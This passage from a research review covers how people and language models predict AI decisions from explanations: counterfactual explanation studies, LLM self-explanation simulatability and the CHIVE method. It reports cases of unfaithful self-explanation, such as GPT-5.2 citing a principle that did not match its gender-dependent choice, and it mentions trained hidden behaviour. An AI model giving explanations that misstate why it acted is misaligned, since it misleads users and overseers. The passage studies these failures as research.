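Trust is the questionnaire's closest measure of perceived counterfactual relevance. Average trust ranged from 1.4 to 5.3, although every scenario stated that its changes would work. Participants had no model to examine, so they presumably judged the claims about salaries and health from what they already knew. A change can reverse a model's output and still seem like nonsense as advice. For example, the pneumonia model that Lipton describes might have classified a high-risk patient as low risk if the patient had also had asthma. That would be true of the model, but doctors would not expect asthma to help.

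The questionnaire had no item on whether an explanation would help someone predict other outputs, so the ratings cannot test the screening conjecture.

Domnich and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce the average ratings, sorted into low, medium and high. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 scored 63% without special training, and Llama 3 70B reached 85% after training on most of the ratings, probably in part because it had seen other ratings of the same scenarios. On six scenarios that were new to it, the trained model scored 81% overall and 88% on satisfaction. It did worst on trust (50%) and feasibility (67%), the two qualities most closely tied to satisfaction. The figures for individual qualities are rough because each is based on only six ratings.

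### Different explanations of the same reversal

Liedeker's group and VanNostrand's group compared algorithm-generated explanations that describe changes that would reverse a model's output. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) had 280 people rate explanations of a credit-risk model. The researchers removed counterfactuals with impossible changes, such as a lower age. In their preliminary results, about 75% of people found the counterfactual explanations understandable, but only about 40% thought they had enough detail, roughly the same share as for a plain list of reasons.

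People were more often content with the detail when an explanation mentioned more features. Across all types of explanation, about 35% were content when it mentioned one feature, 50% when it mentioned two and 60% when it mentioned three. Designers often try to change as few features as possible, which makes the recommendation short but may leave readers feeling that something is missing.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covered. Their 252 participants saw refused loan applications. Some received a single point that would get approval, such as an applicant income of $854. Others received a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model would approve any application within the stated range for every feature.

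People given ranges were significantly more satisfied than people given single points. They also answered more questions about the model correctly, averaging 9.2 out of 12 against 5.5. The format of the explanation (numbers, text or a picture) had no detectable effect on satisfaction. Participants gave their ratings after answering the questions, so people given single points may have been reacting to the difficulty of the test. But both kinds of explanation described changes that would reverse the refusal, so the difference in satisfaction cannot be due to whether the changes worked.

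### Good news, bad news and thinking style

A true counterfactual can also be useless to the person who receives it. Applicant G, with an income of 45, got the loan. "With an income of 35 you would have been refused" describes a change that would reverse the decision, just as the counterfactual offered to A does, but G has little reason to want to know it.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found that people's preferences depend on the outcome in this way. In two studies, one of 216 people and one of 960, participants chose between a counterfactual explanation and a ranked list of the features that mattered most. A one-sided list included only features that counted towards the decision, while a two-sided list also included features that counted against it. The explanations also varied in length and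 in how specific their features were.

The next table converts the published averages into the chance that a typical participant would choose the counterfactual if the explanations were otherwise alike.

| Decision | Against a one-sided list | Against a two-sided list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing an online advertisement | 23% | 47% |
| Refusing a loan (first study) | 54% | 56% |
| Granting a laptop loan | 28% | 14% |
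| Granting a mortgage | 20% | 17% |
| Refusing a laptop loan | 45% | 43% |
| Refusing a mortgage | 51% | 51% |

People clearly disliked counterfactuals for granted loans. For refused loans, counterfactuals did about as well as the lists, and none of those differences was significant, so a bad outcome removed the dislike but did not make counterfactuals the favourite. For advertisements, people liked two-sided lists about as little as counterfactuals.

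Participants answered on behalf of a fictional person, so none of them had been refused a loan. Real applicants might care more about what would have changed the decision.

Ramon and colleagues also measured how deliberately people think, using the three-question cognitive reflection test. The bat-and-ball puzzle is one of the questions, and each has an obvious wrong answer that people must resist. Scores run from 0 to 3. In all five loan conditions, people with higher scores had a stronger preference for specific features over general categories. (In the advertising study, a specific feature was the name of a website and a general one was a topic such as fashion.)

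The link was moderate. It was strongest for explanations of a refused mortgage, where a person with an average score would choose the more specific explanation 79% of the time, compared with 89% for someone one standard deviation higher and 64% for someone one standard deviation lower. The weakest clear link was for a granted laptop loan, where the corresponding figures were 73%, 79% and 65%. There was no clear link for advertisements.

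Careless answering could produce a result like this, since people who click at random would score badly on the test and show weak preferences. But careless answering should also have weakened their preference for longer explanations, and test scores were not significantly linked to that preference. The test also partly measures skill with numbers, and some regular survey-takers already know the answers.

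Deliberate thinkers did not prefer counterfactual explanations, which matters more for the screening conjecture. Test scores had no significant link with liking counterfactuals in five of the six conditions, and for granted laptop loans, people with higher scores liked them less. This is only indirect evidence, because a person can reason about counterfactuals without wanting an explanation in that form.

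### Counterfactual and causal wording

The comparison in *Features of Explainability* was between sentences. Its 127 participants learned to predict whether an app would judge a person to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each practice case they saw the app's answer and one of three kinds of statement:

- Counterfactual: John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5.
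- Causal: John was over the limit because he drank 5 units.
- Description: John was over the limit.

Participants then predicted the app's answers for new people without help. Those who had seen counterfactuals predicted better than those who had seen descriptions, but no better than those who had seen causal explanations. The counterfactual group was still more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted them more.

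Warren and colleagues worry that people may come to trust a system without understanding it any better. However, the counterfactual about John includes a fact missing from the causal sentence, that 3 units would have been few enough. People may have been right to find it more informative, even if the extra facts didn't help them on the later test.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared causal and counterfactual explanations whose content was more closely matched. A causal explanation might say that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and the counterfactual version that he would have been over it if he had drunk on an empty one. In their first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted the system's decisions in 16 new cases.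 They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but did not predict decisions any better with them. Each of the four groups had only 40 to 48 people, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in prediction.

In a second experiment, people made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's, and those who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate. Counterfactuals may therefore have been more helpful, as people reported, but for a task other than simulating the model.

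Prior knowledge also affected the ratings. Some participants judged cases about alcohol and others judged cases about the safety of chemicals, which few people know much about. Participants found the explanations more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals when the system was correct, but less helpful when it was incorrect, presumably because they could tell that something was wrong.

These results may not conflict with Ramon and colleagues' finding that people disliked counterfactuals for good outcomes, because the alternatives were different. Ramon and colleagues used a ranked list, which gives several reasons, while the causal sentences gave only one. People may prefer a counterfactual to a single stated cause and still prefer a list to both.

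### What a computed score leaves out

Elliot's two explanations name the same fact, so they would get the same computed counterfactual relevance score, although people rate the counterfactual wording as more helpful. The score also doesn't reflect whether the recipient can make the change or wants the other outcome. A designer could first remove explanations that call for impossible changes, as Liedeker and colleagues did, and then rank the rest by relevance. It is harder to account for whether people believe the change would work, because that depends on what they already know.

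None of these studies varied the computed score while holding the other qualities fixed. Several varied the wording, the detail or the outcome, but every explanation still named a change that reversed the output. Liu and colleagues varied computed relevance in their graph study but did not measure or control qualities such as feasibility and completeness.

Ordinary counterfactual sentences may also omit the quantity that such an experiment needs to vary. "With an income of 45 you would have had the loan" would be true whether the higher income raised the probability of approval from 30% to 55% or to 95%. The second change has much higher relevance, but the reader cannot tell which one applies. Researchers could show everyone the same sentence, adding a probability of 55% for one group and 95% for the other. The change in income would be equally feasible and the wording equally clear for both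 groups, so a difference in satisfaction would be good evidence that people care how much the named factor matters.

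## Human readers predicting language models from their explanations

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer. In most of the experiments so far, the explanations came from a separate algorithm or from the researchers and took a fixed form, such as a rule, a map or a recommended change. A language model instead gives a paragraph of ordinary reasons, which a reader can apply to many other questions. Chen and colleagues tested such explanations by having readers predict the model's answers to other questions, as in their example of eagles and penguins.

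Their main test in 2023 used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" about pork belly too, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a very similar question.

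### Deciding what an explanation implies

People disagree about which of a model's other answers they can predict from an explanation. In one case, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

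To reduce this disagreement, Chen and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as logical entailment, judging whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to the new question. If the annotator decides that the explanation doesn't directly help, the new question counts as "unsimulatable" and the researchers leave it out of the score. Otherwise, the annotator predicts "yes" or "no", accepting the model's claims even when they are wrong and assuming that the model is correct about anything the explanation leaves out.

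Suppose a model explains that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks because omnivores can. Pigs are omnivores, so the annotator should predict that the model will also answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, even though that answer is wrong. If the explanation had been that omnivores can eat meat, the question about pigs would be unsimulatable.

The rules make the predictions more consistent, but they also prescribe how people reason. The annotators had passed an 11-question exam on the procedure, and an untrained reader might draw different conclusions from the same explanation. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.504, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they used the three options (unsimulatable, yes and no) equally often, two annotators would have agreed on about 67% of questions. On a second task, where the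 model chose the more helpful of two replies to a post, kappa was only 0.265, and the researchers used GPT-4 in place of people for the main results.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score an explanation in two ways. Let C\* be the set of new questions that the explanation settles, h(x′) the answer that the annotator predicts for question x′, and o(x′) the answer that the model gives. Then

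precision = (number of questions in C\* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C\*|

generality = 1 − (1 / [|C\*|(|C\*| − 1)]) Σ α(x′, x″)

where α is the similarity of two questions and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in C\*. Precision is the share of correct predictions. Generality is high when the explanation settles questions that are unlike each other.

Suppose an explanation comes with ten new questions, the annotator finds that it settles six, and the model answers five of those as expected. Precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the four unsettled questions counted as failures, the score would be 50%. Whether to count unsettled questions matters in practice because explanations settled only about 59% of the new StrategyQA questions, even though language models had written those questions to be predictable from the explanation.

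One of the three similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. If an explanation implies the answers to these two questions and "Can robins fly?", every pair has a similarity of 1/3 and generality is 0.67. Replacing the robin question with "Could a sparrow cross a river?" raises generality to 0.89 because the new question shares no words with the others.

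Under this formula, an explanation that settles two dissimilar questions out of ten can score higher on generality than one that settles all ten, because this measure also leaves out unsettled questions. A reader who wants to predict as much as possible would prefer the second explanation.

### What the 2023 scores show

Average precision on StrategyQA was 79.8%. GPT-4's explanations scored about 5.5 points higher than those of the older GPT-3.5. There was no clear difference between step-by-step reasoning written before the answer (a chain of thought) and a justification written after it (a post-hoc explanation). One might have expected the chain of thought to do better, because the model has already written its reasoning when it produces the answer.

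The 80% figure is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted without the explanation, so they could not compute a simulatability gain. Guessing would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, but readers also saw the model's original answer, which may have been enough for some predictions.

They checked that precision falls when explanations are bad. On questions the model had answered correctly, they made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for normal ones. A score below 50% means the forced explanations led readers to expect the opposite of what the model did more often than not. This is reassuring, but the test is easy, since arguing for the wrong answer is about as misleading as an explanation can be. The readers presumably saw the wrong answer along with the explanation,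 so the answer itself may account for part of the gap.

Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.012). Annotators rated plausibility by whether an explanation was factually correct and justified the right answer. The Casablanca explanation is plausible but led to a wrong prediction. Readers could predict the model perfectly from "omnivores can use chopsticks," even though the claim is absurd.

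Chen and colleagues argue that annotation noise can't explain a correlation this low, because annotators' plausibility judgments correlated at 0.388 with each other. But the precision scores are also noisy, because each is based on only a few new questions. With six usable questions and a true precision of 80%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, which could hide real differences between the four explanations compared for each original question. The result is good evidence against a strong link between plausibility and precision, but a modest link could have gone undetected.

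### Does the test measure the explanation or the model's knowledge?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that if a new question is too different from the original, predicting the answer depends on what the model knows about the world. In their example, a model compares the weight of a hummingbird (2 grams) with that of a pea (1 gram). The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A bill weighs about 1 gram, so the reader expects "yes". But a model that compared the weights exactly as it had explained would still answer "no" if it believed a bill weighs 3 grams, and the reader could not have learned of that belief from the explanation.

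Chen and colleagues gave language models the hummingbird question as one of the worked examples of how to write new questions, so it represents the kind of question they wanted. They had also anticipated the problem that a model could answer "no" about pigs and chopsticks without contradicting its explanation if it wrongly believed pigs were not omnivores. They told annotators to rely on human knowledge anyway, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long.

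Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem by using descriptions of people from standard datasets, such as patients who may have heart disease. Each new case differs from the original in at most two features. In the loan example, the new applicant could be like A except for a higher income and a larger debt. The description contains everything that changes, so the reader needs no outside facts.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to measure how well an explanation describes the model's reasoning, the explanation should not lose marks because the model has a false belief about dollar bills. But a false belief will surprise someone who relies on the model as badly as a misleading explanation would, and a test that removes every surprise caused by false beliefs will make the model look more predictable than it is.

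### Predictions before and after reading

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) compares people's predictions with and without the model's explanations, a comparison the 2023 study lacked. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth recruited 28 volunteers, all university students and most of them frequent users of language models. The volunteers saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided. In a second phase, they did the same but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They had to predict every answer, including those that Chen and colleagues would have set aside as unsimulatable.

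There were 50 original questions, each with seven altered versions. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four followed fixed recipes:

- Changed assumption: the question starts from a different situation. "Could you replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars?" becomes a question about Oscars that someone has modified to the size, shape and weight of pins.
- Added context: the question includes one or two relevant facts.
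- Changed word: a similar or broader term replaces the key term.
- Changed strength: "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The last column of the next table gives the approximate score of someone who always repeated GPT-4's original answer. It is based on the published rates at which answers changed across the full sets of altered questions, rather than the 50 used with people.

| Altered question | Correct before | Correct after | Change, points | Correct by repeating the original answer |
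| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 48% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 | 47% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 | 65% |
| Changed word | 76% | 80% | +4 | 60% |
| Changed strength | 82% | 84% | +2 | 60% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 | 54% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, which is between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

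The forced guesses could explain much of the difference between the overall accuracy of 63% and the 80% precision of the earlier study. If readers can infer an answer from the explanation for 59% of questions, and are right on 80% of those and on half of the rest, their overall accuracy is about 68%.

### Can the gain be told from noise?

Hong and Roth report no significance test and acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. They report using 100 questions for each type, which would make the gain about 14 more correct answers out of 700. However, there may have been only 50 answers per type, which would make the gain seven out of 350. Thirteen of the 14 accuracies by type are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 answers per type. The remaining one, 47%, does not fit the published total, but 46% would.

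If one treats the two phases as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +7 points with 700 answers in each phase, and from about −5 to +9 with 350. The study can do better than this because people answered the same questions twice, so only the answers that changed matter. Let b be the number that went from wrong to right and c the number that went from right to wrong. A rough test statistic is

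z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the result is significant at the usual level if z exceeds 1.96. With a net gain of 14, that requires no more than about 50 of the 700 answers to have switched between right and wrong, for example 32 improvements and 18 new errors. With a net gain of seven, it requires no more than about 12 switches in 350. The paper does not report how many answers switched, but some did go from right to wrong, and it would be surprising if people whose confidence rose so much had changed so few answers. The gain is probably indistinguishable from noise.

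The results for single question types are weaker still. The largest gain, for added context, was six answers in 100 or three in 50. Even with no new errors, three improvements would give a p-value of 0.25. Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both humans and language models acting as readers, but the human results do not support "consistently".

They attribute some of the small gains to a ceiling effect, since people were already right about most of the slightly altered questions. The table shows roughly the opposite pattern. People gained an average of four points on the three types where they started at about 78%, and less than one point on the four where they started at about 49%. They had plenty of room to improve on those four types, but were still at chance after reading the explanation.

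The rise in confidence is too large to dismiss as noise. It would be about three standard errors even with only 28 independent ratings in each phase and a generous standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its cause is less certain, and some of the rise could come from practice, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, because nobody repeated the task without explanations. The written guidelines may also have contributed. At one point they say the explanation gives the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it concerned the original question, and anyone who believed this had good reason to feel confident.

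A rise in average confidence could also be harmless if people became sure mainly about the predictions they got right. The paper doesn't break down accuracy by confidence, so it cannot rule this out. But more than a third of the predictions were wrong and the average confidence rating was 4.38, so people must have felt confident about many of their errors.

If the screening conjecture is right, a reader who relied on this kind of confidence for the first check would accept many explanations of little use for prediction.

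### How readers made their predictions

Hong and Roth give four examples of what participants wrote, which illustrate different ways of predicting the model.

Many participants repeated the original answer when the altered question was nearly the same. This worked well, and the explanation added little in those cases. One participant said that GPT-4's explanation about harbor seals at the National Zoo in Washington supported a guess they had already made.

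Other participants found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped most when people could do this. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch at school.

Sometimes the explanation didn't cover the condition that had changed. One explanation depended on "if all conditions align", and the altered question changed a condition. The participant wrote that they weren't sure whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.

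Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that its answer would be that police officers were in danger, but the comparison did not determine its answer to the altered question.

Repeating the original answer looks most like quick judgment, since a person can do it without reading the explanation. Being swayed by a striking detail may also be quick. Applying a criterion takes more work, because the reader has to remember it and check whether the new case meets it. These are guesses from people's written reasons, since Hong and Roth did not measure time or effort. People also wrote their reasons after predicting, so they may have been justifying an answer they had reached in some other way.

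The guidelines also suggested some of these methods. They listed "same conditions, same answer" and "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as typical patterns, and encouraged people to quote the explanation in the second phase. The examples therefore show what readers can do when prompted, and are weaker evidence of what they do unprompted. The advice about opposite conditions may even have made predictions worse. On questions with a changed assumption, people were right only 36% of the time before reading an explanation, worse than chance, possibly because they expected the answer to flip in cases where GPT-4 kept it.

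### Which step made the difference?

Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people diagnose errors in such reasoning, found that some readers started by examining the overall plan, some by going to the key assumptions, and some by looking for repetition as a sign of trouble. Long texts overwhelmed many readers. Readers also checked claims against a web search or their own knowledge, which helps them find mistakes but helps little in predicting how the model would answer another question.

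*LLM4Trust* (2026) has a design similar to Hong and Roth's. People answer the same questions with and without a model's reasoning and rate their confidence. However, the study scores people's answers against the correct ones, so it does not test whether they can predict the model.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied counterfactual relevance by testing whether people can tell which sentence in a model's reasoning affected a later one. They removed one earlier sentence at a time, left the others in place and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving simple arithmetic problems.

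Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. They saw the reasoning up to the later sentence, along with what that sentence would have become, and chose which of four earlier sentences had caused the later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their education and experience with AI made no clear difference. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

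One question shows why the task is hard. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might choose the earlier sentence that repeats these figures. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers removed that remark, the model instead wrote about what to find first.

The repeated figures have no counterfactual relevance here because the model can still read them in the problem, which acts as a backup cause, so the test doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence with the figures. The test also measures effects on the next thing the model writes, and a remark can change the order of the steps without changing the final answer. Levy and colleagues conclude that people misread how the model uses its own text, which is fair if "uses" means the effect of deleting a sentence.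 Showing that people are as wrong about what determines the answer would take a different test.

Liu and colleagues' participants could see the network's output after each removal, but readers of a written explanation usually have to predict that output themselves. If they are as poor at this as the 80 people in the sentence test, even readers who think carefully about counterfactuals may identify the wrong cause.

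## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

In many recent tests of explanations, a language model replaces the human participant. It receives what the participant would have seen and predicts how the explained model will answer.

Researchers use language models in place of human readers mainly to save time. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors, both with and without explanations, which required 1.26 million predictions. At one minute per prediction, people would have taken 21,000 hours.

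*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), by Valerie Chen, Nari Johnson and colleagues, introduced a similar method called SimEvals. They trained a program on the information that participants in a planned study would receive, including the explanations, and measured how accurately it did the participants' task. If the program fails with some kind of explanation, the explanation probably lacks information that a person would need. A person might still fail where the program succeeds, because the program can learn from far more examples than a participant would sit through. SimEvals was meant to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, whereas several of the newer studies use predictors instead of people.

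### Normalized simulatability gain

A predictor that is right 95% of the time without explanations can gain at most five points, however good the explanations are. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 30%. NSG is zero if explanations make no difference and negative if they make predictions worse.

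The score becomes unstable when the predictor already does well. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives an NSG of 30%, but one more point of accuracy would raise it to 40%, compared with only 33% in the first example.

Many other tests of the accuracy of a language model's explanations put a misleading hint in a question and check whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests stop working as models improve, because the hints seldom mislead newer models. They instead used pairs of nearly identical cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The predictor received the model's decision on one case and predicted the model's decision on the other.

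Explanations raised the predictor's accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, the net effect was the same as correcting about a third of the predictor's mistakes.

No explanation could have corrected all the wrong predictions, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG by assuming a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the actual NSG was 35.6%; for Gemma-3-27B, they were 91.0% and 34.9%. The actual scores were therefore somewhat under half of the possible maximum.

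The averages also hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the larger commercial models. If the count includes questions that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, it overstates how often explanations mislead.

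In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Gender had high counterfactual relevance here, but the principle cited in the explanation would have produced the same choice both times.

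Most of the errors did not follow this pattern. When models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The features that models explained worst were also not always the most influential ones. In the breast cancer data, the severity of the tumour influenced the models' decisions most, but changing it did not make misleading explanations more common. Changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made them 1.8 times as common.

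### Does a model explain itself better than another model would?

An explanation might help the predictor by giving sensible reasons for an answer, even if they weren't the model's own. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
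| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, a significant difference in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

However, explanations borrowed from another model gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. The comparison is also a fairly weak test of privileged knowledge, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had no chance to study how the first model behaves. An outsider who had seen many of the first model's decisions might have explained them just as well.

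### CHIVE: measuring causes first

In the tests above, the explained model made routine classifications. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour, mostly in response to prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
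3. The investigator edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. The target answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma's answers gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 cases. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake.

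| Parameter names | Answers with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

This resembles the earlier example of a model that needs both of its inputs. Changing either name removes most of the error, so each name is necessary for the error, but neither alone produces it at close to the original rate.

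CHIVE turns the edits into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out the claims in between. With 30 answers before and 30 after, the standard error of a measured change can be as large as 13 points, so an edit with a measured change of 35 points could easily have a true effect below 30. Leaving out the middle removes most of these doubtful labels, but also the hardest questions.

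CHIVE's labels measure counterfactual relevance, meaning how much each edit changed the output. Its score measures counterfactual simulatability, meaning how well the predictor anticipated those changes. The false claims are difficult test cases because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

### Three interpretability tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of them. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into a list of features, each with a short label.

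The predictor read the conversation and a claim, and could use one tool up to five times. The next table gives the chance that it rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
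| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Members of the team had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The team also tried different settings, a second target model and an overnight search for better prompts, but found no improvement.

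The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only three of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on Twitch, a video site. The user had not named a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Replacing that default eliminated the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name and that the default didn't matter. Its estimated probability that the edit would have an effect fell from 56% to 32%.

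More generally, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so overall accuracy changed little.

The tools may still be useful for other purposes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that similar tools have helped find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, where the activations contain something that does not come from the conversation. They also concede that success on CHIVE has no direct use, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

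### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues reported success with explanations written by the models themselves, so their result is not directly comparable with the failure of these tools. But Karvonen and colleagues also tested such explanations, asking two Qwen models to explain their behavior and giving the answers to five predictors of varying strength. The explanations did not improve predictions for either model.

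They suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. In the classification data, each case is a short list of features, and a model's explanation can identify which features mattered and in which direction. The next case changes one or two of those features. CHIVE's conversations are often long, and an explanation may omit the detail that the edit changes.

CHIVE selects cases in which a model's explanation of its own behavior is likely to be wrong. A model that wrongly answers that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9 would probably justify its arithmetic if asked why, since it has not detected the mistake or traced it to the parameter names.

 

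Applying CHIVE's selection step to the medical and income cases would test this. If explanations stopped helping on the surprising decisions, the choice of cases would account for at least part of the disagreement. If they still helped, the short, structured descriptions would be the more likely reason.

The two papers also disagree about whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about how one of them responds to edits, then compared their predictions. Neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model did. The outside model had evidence that it lacked in Mayne and colleagues' comparison, but the experiment tested predictions rather than written explanations.

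Training made models better at predicting how edits would affect them, to about the level of Opus reading the same conversation. Training them to write better explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts also trained models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to simulate. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

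### Predicting the model by solving the task

Hase and Bansal had to stop people from scoring well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model. Language models can take the same shortcut. If asked to predict which profession a classifier will assign to a short biography, a language model can read the biography and answer "surgeon" without considering the classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that predictors often do something like this.

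Predictors received a description of the task, sometimes with 20 examples of the classifier's outputs and explanations of its behaviour, and had to predict the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts. The classifier misclassified half of the texts in each set of 40, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score about 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors that had seen only the task description and the names of the classes scored above 70%. To score 70%, a predictor that matches all of the classifier's correct outputs must also match 40% of its errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Predictors can apparently do this from general knowledge, presumably because the same ambiguous texts mislead both models.

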